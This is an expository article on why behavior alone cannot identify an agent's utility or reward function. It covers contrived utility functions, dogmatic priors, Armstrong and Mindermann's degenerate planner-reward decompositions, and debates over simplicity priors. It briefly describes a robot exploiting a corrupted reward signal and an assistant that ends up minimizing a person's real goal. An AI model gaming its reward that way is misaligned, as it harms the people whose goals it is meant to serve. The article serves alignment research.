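# Simplicity priors and the contrived utility functions that fit any behavior

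## Why every behavior is optimal for some utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers use utility functions to describe goals. An agent with a given utility function acts to maximize its expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Researchers also infer utility functions from behavior, by observing a person, an animal or a machine and asking which function would explain what it does.

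Asking which utility function a behavior optimizes has a well-known defect, which is that every behavior optimizes some utility function, and usually a great many. A chess program that loses every game plays perfectly if its goal is to lose those games in exactly that way. Hardly anyone would ascribe that goal to the program, but ruling it out requires a further principle. The most obvious one is simplicity, which a simplicity prior makes precise by giving a goal less weight the longer its description.

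### Policies, environments and expected utility

A robot stands in front of a door. At each step it either pushes or waits, then observes whether the door is open or shut. A history is the record of actions and observations so far, such as "push, shut, push, open". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define a policy, written π, as a function from histories to actions. A policy therefore fixes what the robot does after every possible history, even those that will never occur, such as histories that begin with a wait when π always pushes. Over two steps the robot may have to act after any of five histories (the empty one and the four possible after one step), so it has 2⁵ = 32 possible policies. Over three steps it has about two million.

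The environment, written ζ, is the rule or probability distribution by which actions lead to observations. Suppose the door is open with probability 0.8 after a push and 0.3 after a wait, regardless of what happened before, and let the utility function U count how many times the robot sees the door open in two steps. "Always push" then has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and "always wait" has 0.6. A policy that pushes first, then pushes again only if the door is shut, has 0.8 + (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 1.2. No policy beats 1.6, so "always push" is optimal for U in this environment. A utility function that ignores the door and subtracts a point for every push makes "always wait" optimal.

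Much of the literature uses reward functions, which score single steps. The utility of a history is then the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

### Building the contrived utility function

The third policy came out second best at opening doors. It becomes optimal if the goal changes, and one recipe for changing the goal works for any policy π. Pay a reward of 1 at each step as long as every action so far is the one π prescribes. From the first departure on, pay 0 forever:

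$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = \pi(h_{<k}) \text{ for every } k \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_k$ is the action at step k and $h_{<k}$ is the history before it. The sum of these rewards is $U_\pi$, the contrived utility function for π.

To see that π is optimal for this utility function, compare it with any rival policy. The two act alike until some step k at which the rival first departs from π, and until then the environment responds to both in the same way. Both have k − 1 points by then. The rival gets no more, while π gets at least one more. So no rival beats π, and a rival can tie only if all its departures come after histories that never occur. The argument holds for any ζ, including one in which the door cannot open. If the run never ends, discounting keeps the sums finite and the argument is the same. In the example, the third policy now scores 2,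 the maximum, while "always push" scores 1.2, because it departs from the third policy whenever the first push succeeds.

The construction is old and exists in slightly different forms. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah) gives 1 point whenever the current action is the one π would take after the current history, even if earlier actions departed from π. This makes π optimal when all runs last equally long, but it can fail when an action ends the run. Suppose π walks through a trapdoor at step three and earns 3 points. A rival that skips the trapdoor loses a point at that step, then does what π would do for another 97 harmless steps and ends with 99. Giving no points after the first departure from π fixes this.

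The same construction can also prove that a right reward function exists. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for teaching AI systems what their users want, starts from the set H of all histories in which a system behaves as intended, and rewards the system if and only if its history is in H. The proof works as long as H is not empty. The paper then asks whether a learned model could represent this function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Those questions are the hard part, because the proof takes H as given, and H already contains all the information about which behavior is intended.

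The recipe assumes that π is deterministic. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a similar recipe for policies that randomize, assuming that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. The logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities then works as a reward function that explains the behavior perfectly, because taking its exponential gives back the same probabilities.

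### Constant utility and dogmatic beliefs

A simpler way to make a policy optimal is to assign every history the same utility. All 32 of the robot's policies then have the same expected utility, so each is optimal.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met this problem in 2000, when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering a reward function from behavior. (Rudolf Kalman had asked a version of the question in 1964, as *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts: given a control law, which functions does it optimize?) Ng and Russell worked with rewards that attach to states of the world. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their test: a list R of rewards, one for each state, makes π optimal exactly when, for every action a,

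$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving from state to state under π and under a, and γ is the discount factor. Apart from a factor of γ, the left side is what the agent would lose, in each state, by taking a once and then returning to π. When R = 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies. Amin and Singh point out that zero reward remains a solution however many new environments an observer puts the agent in.

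An observer who can choose the environments freely can recover any non-constant reward function, up to scale and an added constant, and the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. But this result assumes that rewards depend on states. The contrived utility function depends on the agent's own record of actions, and the agent's policy π is optimal for it in every environment, so no choice of environments can rule it out.

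A third loophole changes the agent's beliefs instead of its utility function. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior covering every computable environment, with rewards between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, they build an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. They then give this environment a high prior probability. If the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the punishing environment, a departure from π can be worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, so the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The odds stay at 100 to 1 while the agent follows π, because the punishing environment and the normal one produce identical observations.

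Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. They prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy has such a prior, under which each action the policy takes is the only optimal one. They also construct an "indifference prior", under which observations don't depend on actions during the agent's lifetime. This belief makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility function would.

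Zambrano (2005) proved a general form of this result in economics. If an analyst knows neither a decision maker's payoffs nor their beliefs, any sequence of actions solves some problem of maximizing utility under uncertainty.

Added exploration can partly cure AIXI of dogmatism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, for example, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. This helps someone building an agent but does little for someone watching one, because the agent they are watching may be dogmatic. A robot that never pushes may badly want the door open but be certain that a push would bring down the building.

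### What the claim leaves open

Someone who learns that the robot maximizes some utility function has learned nothing about what it will do, because all 32 policies are still possible. Watching one two-step run settles the robot's action after only two of the five histories. Eight policies remain, each with a contrived utility function that fits the run, and every combination of actions after the other three histories is still possible. No one can use a contrived function to predict behavior in a new situation without already knowing what π does there.

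In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make the same complaint about constant utility functions, because describing something as an agent with one yields no false predictions but no "non-vacuous predictions" either. They reserve the label "non-trivial agent" for things whose behavior changes when the mechanisms around them change. This excludes anything that behaves the same way regardless of those changes, but it still includes something that changes its behavior for no reason, since a constant utility function fits that too.

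Several theorems show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions must act as if it maximized expected utility. Some people have concluded from this that a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue goals in the ordinary, worrying sense. Shah objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system with no goal in the ordinary sense also maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any history of behavior is compatible with coherence, since the agent's utility function might rank that history above all others. Even so, advanced AI systems may well have goals, for instance because developers train them on outcomes, but the case for that has to rest on facts about how people build them.

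This also matters for anyone trying to infer a system's goals from its behavior. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that will set the pizza down in traffic if its map is wrong. He asks for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure both in an AI system. Behavior alone doesn't determine a unique answer, even under much stronger assumptions than those in the robot example. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even if the observer knows the environment exactly and knows how noisily the agent chooses, the reward function is determined only up to a "potential", which assigns an arbitrary number to each state. If we add reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher number and subtract reward when it moves to a lower one, then with the right discounting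 these changes cancel out over any route and leave the behavior unchanged.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

Contrived goals look like cheating because the behavior they are meant to explain is already written into them. Description length can measure how much information they contain. The description length K of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a short description because a one-line loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter one.

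K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program written in one language runs in another if a fixed-length interpreter comes first. That number can be large, and someone who picks the language after seeing an object can give that object a one-bit description. Leike and Hutter get their indifference prior from a specially chosen language, in which every program is longer than the agent's lifetime. They call the choice unnatural, but also report that attempts to identify which language is natural have not succeeded.

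A simplicity prior gives each object x a weight of

$$2^{-K(x)},$$

so that every additional bit halves the weight, and a goal that takes 20 bits more to state than another starts out about a million times less plausible. Ng and Russell already used a rough version of the idea. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, among the reward functions that fit the behavior they preferred those with small rewards, and their penalty favored functions that are zero in all but a few states. They also preferred functions that put a wide gap between the best action and the runner-up, which zero reward does not.

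A program for $U_\pi$ can consist of a program for π and a few fixed lines that compare actions, so K($U_\pi$) is at most K(π) plus a constant. It can be much smaller, because $U_\pi$ gives no reward after the first departure from π and so depends only on what π does at the histories π itself can bring about. $U_\pi$ must still encode that part of π, since one can recover it by trying each action after each of those histories and seeing which one earns the reward. Over ten steps the robot can face 349,525 histories, and a policy with no pattern takes about that many bits to write down in full. Such a policy can bring about only 1,023 of them, so its contrived utility function needs about a thousand bits. A short program can count open doors, so the simplicity prior gives that goal far more weight than the contrived utility function.

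The simplicity prior's case against contrived utility functions is much weaker when the policy is simple. "Always push" has a very short description, so the contrived utility function that rewards pushing does too, and its description is quite possibly shorter than that of counting open doors. The constant function is shorter than either, and every policy is optimal for it. On its own, the prior therefore favors the constant function, which explains nothing. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann makes this weakness far more general. The main fix is to weigh the length of a goal against how rarely a random policy would do as well at it.

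## Why preferring short descriptions does not exclude contrived goals

The chess program that loses every game may want to win but play badly. Anyone who allows for this has to infer both what the program wants and how well it pursues it from the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a preference for short descriptions can settle both questions. They proved that certain absurd answers always have close to the shortest description available. They also argued, without a proof, that the sensible answer has a considerably longer description. Critics dispute this second claim.

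### Planners and decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent in a world with a list of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from state to state. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and a policy π picks one action in each state. (A state can include the whole history so far, so the setting still covers agents with memory.) A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains everything about how the agent turns goals into actions, including its skill, its forgetfulness and its false beliefs. A planner and a reward function form a decomposition of π if

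$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The natural decomposition of the chess program pairs a weak planner with a reward for winning, but a flawless planner with a reward for losing exactly as the program does would produce the same moves. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid choosing between such pairs by fixing the planner in advance, usually as one that is optimal or makes random slips. But people also make systematic errors, and a method that allows only for random slips will treat a repeated error as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore do not fix the planner in advance.

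Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is.

Even complete knowledge of a robot's behavior can reveal nothing about its reward function. Suppose the robot at the door has two states (door open, door shut) and two actions, and each state-action pair has a reward of −1, 0 or 1. There are 4 policies and 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner picks one policy for each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. Now an observer learns that the robot pushes when the door is shut and waits when it is open. For each reward function, exactly 4⁸⁰ planners produce this behavior. An observer who began with equal weight on every pair of planner and reward function therefore still has equal weight on all 81 reward functions.

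Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. Here, the behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

### How much an ignorant assistant can lose

Suppose an AI assistant has to serve a person whose reward function it can't identify. Let σ be the assistant's own policy and $V_R(\sigma)$ the total reward it can expect under R. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

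$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) = \max_{\sigma'} V_R(\sigma') - V_R(\sigma).$$

If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\sigma',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R).$$

So no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for an agent whose reward signal may be faulty. In Everitt's example, a household robot gets high reward readings while it stands in the shower. The robot cannot tell whether the readings are right, so it may gain nothing by staying there, or it may give up a real reward to bake worthless cakes.

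The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so the mirror image of R is 1 − R. With rewards between −1 and 1 it is −R. Whatever a policy gains under R it loses under −R, so its two regrets have a fixed sum:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, -R) = \max_{\sigma'} V_R(\sigma') - \min_{\sigma'} V_R(\sigma').$$

The right side is the most regret any policy can have under R. For the R that makes it largest, at least one of the two regrets on the left must be at least half of that largest value.

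Suppose ten steps can bring anything from −10 to 10 points. An assistant that maximizes R has a regret of 0 if R is right and 20 if −R is right. One that always scores 0 has a regret of 10 in both cases, and no policy has a regret below 10 in both.

A referee whose report is on the NIPS page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) saw little new in this part, because the planner plays the same role as the faulty sensor in Everitt's theorem. The referee thought the part on simplicity was the new and important one. The bound applies to the worst case, and an assistant with good reason to think R more likely than −R can do better on average. People usually get around No Free Lunch theorems like this one by giving more weight to simple hypotheses.

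### Three degenerate decompositions

In this setting, a simplicity prior has to apply to the planner p and the reward function R together, because a short reward function might fit the behavior only with an enormous planner. The relevant measure is therefore K(p, R), the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward decompositions that exist for every policy and that nobody would accept as an account of a person.

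The indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, comes from the proof of the first theorem and returns π for any input. The paper pairs it with a reward of zero everywhere. Together they describe a person who wants nothing and follows π anyway.

The greedy planner, $p_g$, takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function $R_\pi$, which assigns 1 to the action π prescribes in the current state and 0 to any other. $R_\pi$ is the step-by-step form of the contrived utility function. The trapdoor that can defeat this form does not affect the greedy planner, which uses only the current step's reward. On this account, the person is perfectly rational and their only goal is to act as they do.

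The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Paired with the reward function $-R_\pi$, it describes a person who hates everything they do and does it because they are perfectly irrational.

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so if (p, R) is a decomposition of π, (−p, −R) is one too. If the first pair describes a clumsy chess player who wants to win, the second describes a player who makes the same moves but wants to lose, and whose planning works against that goal.

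### The accounting

All of these come from any given decomposition by a few simple steps. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

- attach the zero reward to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
- apply a planner to its reward function, which gives the policy;
- put a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function;
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it;
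- turn a policy into the reward function for following it.

Each of these operations needs only a few lines in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop over the actions that keeps the best one so far. Chaining the operations can turn any decomposition of π into each of the degenerate pairs. For example, applying the planner to the reward function, turning the resulting policy into a planner, and attaching the zero reward gives the indifferent pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of four such conversions (one to each degenerate pair, and one that negates both parts) ever lengthens the shortest description by more than c bits.

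With that definition the main result is quick to prove. Let (p\*, R\*) be the shortest decomposition of π, whatever it may be. Converting it into the indifferent pair costs at most c bits, so

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c.$$

The same argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three lie within c bits of the minimum, for every policy.

The result for the negated pair is just as short. Negating both parts of (p, R) adds at most c bits. Negating them again gives back (p, R), so the way back also adds at most c bits, and therefore

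$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c.$$

An example with invented numbers shows what these inequalities allow. A delivery robot moves through a building with a million states and has two possible actions in each, so a plain table of its policy would take a million bits. Its designers can state its reward function, parcels delivered, in 100 bits and its planner, which looks ten steps ahead and ignores stairs, in 300, so the intended decomposition takes 400 bits. The six operations, in the order listed, take 5, 20, 10, 10, 10 and 15 bits.

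| Decomposition | Bits, built from the intended pair | Bits, if a 340-bit program outputs the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | 400 | 400 |
| Negated pair | 410 | 410 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 425 | 355 |
| Greedy planner, reward for following π | 445 | 375 |
| Anti-greedy planner, its negative | 455 | 385 |

The longest conversion takes 55 bits, so the language is c-reasonable for c = 55. In the middle column, the shortest way to produce the policy is to use the intended pair. The shortest degenerate pairs therefore copy the intended pair and add something to it, which makes them longer. A difference of 25 bits is small next to 400, but under a simplicity prior it makes the intended pair about 34 million times more probable than the indifferent one. In the last column, another program produces the policy in 340 bits without using the intended planner and reward function.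 The indifferent pair can use that program, which makes it 45 bits shorter than the intended pair and about 35 trillion times more probable.

Both columns are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions, which show that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity but don't show how complex the intended pair is.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. A natural complaint about the greedy pair is that it wastes time, since it has to run π once for every available action before it picks one. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The indifferent pair passes easily, because it takes no longer to run than π does. The greedy pair passes too if the planner can read the source code of the reward function: it notices that the code merely wraps π, and runs π once. Limiting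 only the planner's length, or only the reward function's, leaves in place a degenerate pair whose other half carries all the bits. Requiring the two halves to be about equally long invites a mixture that treats some states the indifferent way and the rest the greedy way. (Vanessa Kosoy, who also charges for computation, holds that behavior can suffice after all.)

### What is proved and what is conjectured

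The propositions hold for any c-reasonable language, but how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the larger claim fails in a language rigged to give the intended pair a one-symbol description.

The size of c was one of the NIPS referee's main complaints. In the version the referee read, the number of pairs that could count as "among the simplest" grew exponentially with c, and the paper gave no upper limit for c. Rohin Shah raises another limitation in his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument. The proof is about Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the techniques machine learning engineers use to favor simple models, though Shah thinks those would fail too.

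Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended decomposition is much longer than the minimum. They can't prove this because they have no formal definition of "intended". They use the word to mean a decomposition that agrees with human judgments about when people are being rational, and they note that formalizing this would probably amount to solving the whole problem. They offer three arguments for the conjecture.

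One reason is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A correct planner has to capture the size of this effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more prone to it. From a planner and a reward function, one can compute how far the person falls short of their own goals in every possible situation, so the pair must contain all of this information. For the degenerate pairs, this calculation is trivial because the shortfall is always zero for the first two and always one point per step for the third.

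Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people's judgments of rationality depend on who is judging. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. The Allais paradox is a set of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers violate expected utility theory. In experiments on it, subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say about their own values. A decomposition that settles all these questions contains facts about the judge as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that it contains more information than the policy and so takes more bits to describe.

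Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long tried to find a rule for inferring preferences from behavior. The most explicit one, the economists' theory of revealed preference, assumes that people are rational and fails where they aren't.

Later authors don't always distinguish the theorem from the conjecture, though some citations need only the theorem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper for the claim that nobody can infer preferences from behavior alone, and the one-line theorem about planners is enough to support that claim. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) says the result shows that a learner biased toward joint simplicity always faces several degenerate solutions. This is also accurate, provided it doesn't mean that the learner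 chooses one of them.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the conjecture has very little support. The intended decomposition might be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior. Humans would then belong in the middle column of the table, where each degenerate pair contains the intended one plus a few bits of wrapper code. A search through programs in order of length would reach the intended pair first.

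Kokotajlo thinks that none of the three arguments counts for much against this possibility. Human bias may be enormously complicated, but so is human behavior, and the first argument depends on whether the intended pair is longer than the shortest program for that behavior. A pair that contains more information than the policy need not be longer, because every program that produces a policy settles some facts that the policy leaves open. The failures of philosophers and economists are weak evidence because nobody has tried to list all decompositions in order of length.

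He also argues that the same reasoning would undermine the use of simplicity as a guide in physics, which few people reject. Physicists decompose the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and that decomposition also has degenerate rivals. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law specifying everything that happens. Or the initial conditions could contain the whole of history, and the laws could do nothing. The true laws are complicated and contain information that the list of events doesn't, and physicists haven't found them all.

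Armstrong replied that physicists only want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy, and simplicity may well be enough for that. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. This theory and general relativity will always make the same predictions, so a physicist can use either without harm. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions forever, but an AI that maximizes one may bring about a very different world from an AI that maximizes the other.

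Kokotajlo answered that physicists need their decomposition into laws and conditions too. To work out what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, they change the conditions and keep the laws. If the only law were that history happens as it did, they would have to conclude that posting the codes would have changed nothing.

Armstrong compared the two kinds of decomposition to compressed files. The indifferent pair unpacks into the policy and a blank page, while the intended pair unpacks into the policy and a large, detailed record of the person's biases. The intended pair's file should therefore be larger, unless some simple rule computes the biases from the policy, and nobody has found such a rule. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong has to show, because if the shortest program for the behavior uses the intended planner and reward function,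 it already includes the record of biases.

Kokotajlo is right about the logic. The two of them disagree about one number,

$$K(p, R) - K(\pi),$$

which is how many more bits the intended decomposition takes than the policy alone. It is 60 in the last column of the table, and close to zero if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. None of Armstrong and Mindermann's three arguments gives an estimate of it for humans. But the hypothesis is also a strong one. It requires the most economical description of a human brain's output to divide neatly into a goal and a way of pursuing it, along the same lines that people would draw. Kokotajlo himself doubts this. He expects a mature science of the brain to use many components, with no obvious answer as to which of them count as goals. He concluded that Armstrong and Mindermann had not made their case, and still suspected that simplicity isn't enough.

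The negated pair is a separate problem, on which the two sides did not fully answer each other. Armstrong took it as proof that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Kokotajlo replied that anyone can add two canceling minus signs to any theory, and that scientists have no trouble preferring the version without them. This reply works with the numbers in the table, where the negated pair is ten bits longer and the intended pair is therefore 1,024 times more probable. If those are the only two candidates, expected reward is (1,024 − 1)/1,025 times R, so an assistant that maximizes it acts exactly as if it were certain of R. But the reply works only if the intended pair is shorter, and Armstrong and Mindermann's inequality allows either pair to be shorter. In a language that makes the negated pair one bit shorter, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of −R, and the same assistant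 minimizes R, the person's actual goal.

### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible state, including states in which someone has drugged or manipulated them. No further behavior remains to be seen. Every decomposition of π gives that behavior a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds between any two of them stay where the prior put them:

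$$\frac{P(p_1, R_1 \mid \pi)}{P(p_2, R_2 \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(p_1, R_1)}{P(p_2, R_2)}.$$

Amin and Singh show that an observer who chooses the environments can recover a reward function that depends on states. Their result doesn't carry over to cases where the planner is unknown, because their observer knows that the agent is optimal. Skalse and Abate describe similar work that uses data from several environments to narrow down the reward function, but there too the observer assumes a planner in advance.

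People's statements about their own goals are also behavior. A man on the sofa who says he would rather be exercising may be reporting a preference he fails to act on, or he may be saying what he thinks others want to hear. The indifferent planner reproduces his statement as easily as the rest of his behavior.

Looking inside the agent may reveal more about its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think she will probably lose, based on his confidence. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet both lead her to call. The program in her head could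 show which one she has, because one version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

This works only for someone who already knows what the parts of the program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" may not represent the chance of winning, and neurons don't have names.

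Sometimes even a complete and readable program doesn't settle what an agent wants. Armstrong describes an agent with two buttons. Its whole program is to press the first until an outsider presses a third button, then switch to the second, and switch back if the outsider presses again. The agent may prefer the first button, and the outsider's signal overrides that preference. It may prefer the second, and the signal frees it to act on that preference. Or the signal may change which button it prefers.

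### Normative assumptions

People routinely ascribe goals and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior. Examples include "people who shout with red faces are angry" and "this apparent preference is genuine."

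A normative assumption can be modest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah et al., 2019) tries to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But to make the planner learnable, Shah and colleagues had to replace an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one, and they lost far more accuracy than they had gained. Armstrong and Mindermann still call an early version of the work promising. One of its variants starts from a nearly rational planner, which is a normative assumption, and adjusts it to fit the data.

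People disagree about how much one has to assume. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a single ordinary observation seems to rule out the degenerate goals. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. A negated reward function implies that he wanted to be stabbed, and a zero reward implies that he didn't care. Armstrong agreed that one bit of information is enough to reject any particular reward function of this kind. That bit comes from the premise that the man wanted what he chose, which is an assumption about his planner. But Armstrong expects many other wrong reward functions to be simpler than the right one, and he thinks that by the time someone has excluded them all, they have written out the right one by hand. In the last column of the table, picking out the intended pair takes roughly 60 bits beyond the policy itself, but nobody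 knows the figure for a human being.

Everitt and colleagues offer some support for Armstrong's caution. They add the sensible assumption that the faulty sensor misreports the reward in at most two states, but they still construct cases with n doubtful states in which standard agents lose 1 − 1/n of a point per step in the long run. With a hundred such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

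Another reader of Armstrong's post suggested two conditions that are far more general than a list of forbidden goals. The reward function should be simple, and the person's behavior should score much better on it than random behavior would. The zero reward fails the second condition because every policy scores equally well on it. The reader expected the remaining errors to be subtler, such as mistaking a means for an end. A reply raised the harder problem that human actions may be making some terrible future more likely than random actions would, in which case an AI applying the test might conclude that people want that future.

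## Scoring a goal by how far a policy beats random policies

We need to weigh simplicity against success, because simplicity alone favors the constant utility function and success alone favors the contrived one. That requires a common unit. Description length is already in bits, and we can measure success in bits too, based on how rarely a random policy would do as well.

### Counting the policies that do at least as well

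Draw a policy π′ at random from a baseline distribution ξ, and ask how likely it is to match or beat π on the utility function U in the environment ζ. The random-policy score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance:

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_\zeta[U(\pi')] \ge \mathbb{E}_\zeta[U(\pi)]\,\big].$$

The score is 1 bit if half of all random policies do at least as well as π, and 10 bits if one in 1,024 does.

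The robot that can push a door or wait has 32 policies, assumed here to be equally likely. Four of them get the door open as often as "always push" does. These are "always push" itself and three policies that differ from it only in what they would do after an initial wait, which never happens because they push first. So "always push" scores −log₂(4/32) = 3 bits. The policy that pushes first, then pushes again only if the door is shut, scores 1.4 bits because 12 policies, including itself, do at least as well. "Always wait" ranks last and scores 0. But the policy that scored 1.4 bits scores 3 bits on its own contrived utility function, the most that any policy can score here, so g needs a penalty for complexity.

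Under a constant utility function, every policy ties. Because the definition counts policies that do "at least as well", the probability is 1 and the score is 0. If it counted only policies that do strictly better, the probability would be 0 and the score would be infinite.

The score also depends on ζ, and the definition takes ζ as given. An observer who could choose ζ after seeing the behavior could invent an environment in which the agent's actions lead to whatever goal the observer likes, much as a dogmatic prior does. (Vanessa Kosoy's later measures of agency charge for the beliefs ascribed to an agent as well as for its goal.)

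### Where the score comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), first for outcomes rather than policies. He started with the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one that happened. The agent's "optimization power" in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction, so an agent that reaches the top millionth of outcomes has about 20 bits. Yudkowsky added that someone who has a utility function and knows the consequences of plans could measure plans the same way, by asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. The same measure applied to policies instead of plans is g.

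He also noticed the problem of contrived goals. Thirty coin flips will produce some random-looking string, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would have shown 30 bits of optimization power. To rule out such a mind, he proposed that ascribing a goal should shorten the total description of what happens, even after counting the bits needed to state the goal.

Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, put the measure into its present form with Alexander Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical universe. They call g the agent's "physicalist intelligence" and write it in terms of losses, so that a random policy counts if its loss is no greater than the agent's. They suggest simplicity priors for both ξ and ζ. They also point out that g can't be infinite in their setting. A simple way to see why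 there is a limit is that a random draw may turn up the agent's own policy. Whatever the goal, therefore,

$$g(\pi \mid U) \le -\log_2 \xi(\pi).$$

*PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, adds the complexity penalty K(U) and measures how much of an agent something is by the net score, g(π|U) − K(U). Without the penalty, an ordinary table would score extremely well on the goal of being exactly the table it is. The penalty gives that goal a low net score because the goal contains a complete description of the table.

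Jeremy Gillen, Thomas Larsen and James Crook took these ideas from Kosoy's framework in *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), as part of a proposal for an AI that infers what its operator wants. They were unsure which ζ to use. If ζ is the AI's current beliefs, the comparison may begin when the agent is about to die, which makes any policy hard to evaluate. A simplicity prior over environments avoids this problem, but it puts most of its weight on extremely simple worlds and so favors agents that do well in worlds unlike the real one.

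### From a score to a probability

The weighting that Gillen, Larsen and Crook use multiplies a simplicity prior by a factor for success:

$$P(U) \;\propto\; 2^{-K(U)} \cdot 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)}.$$

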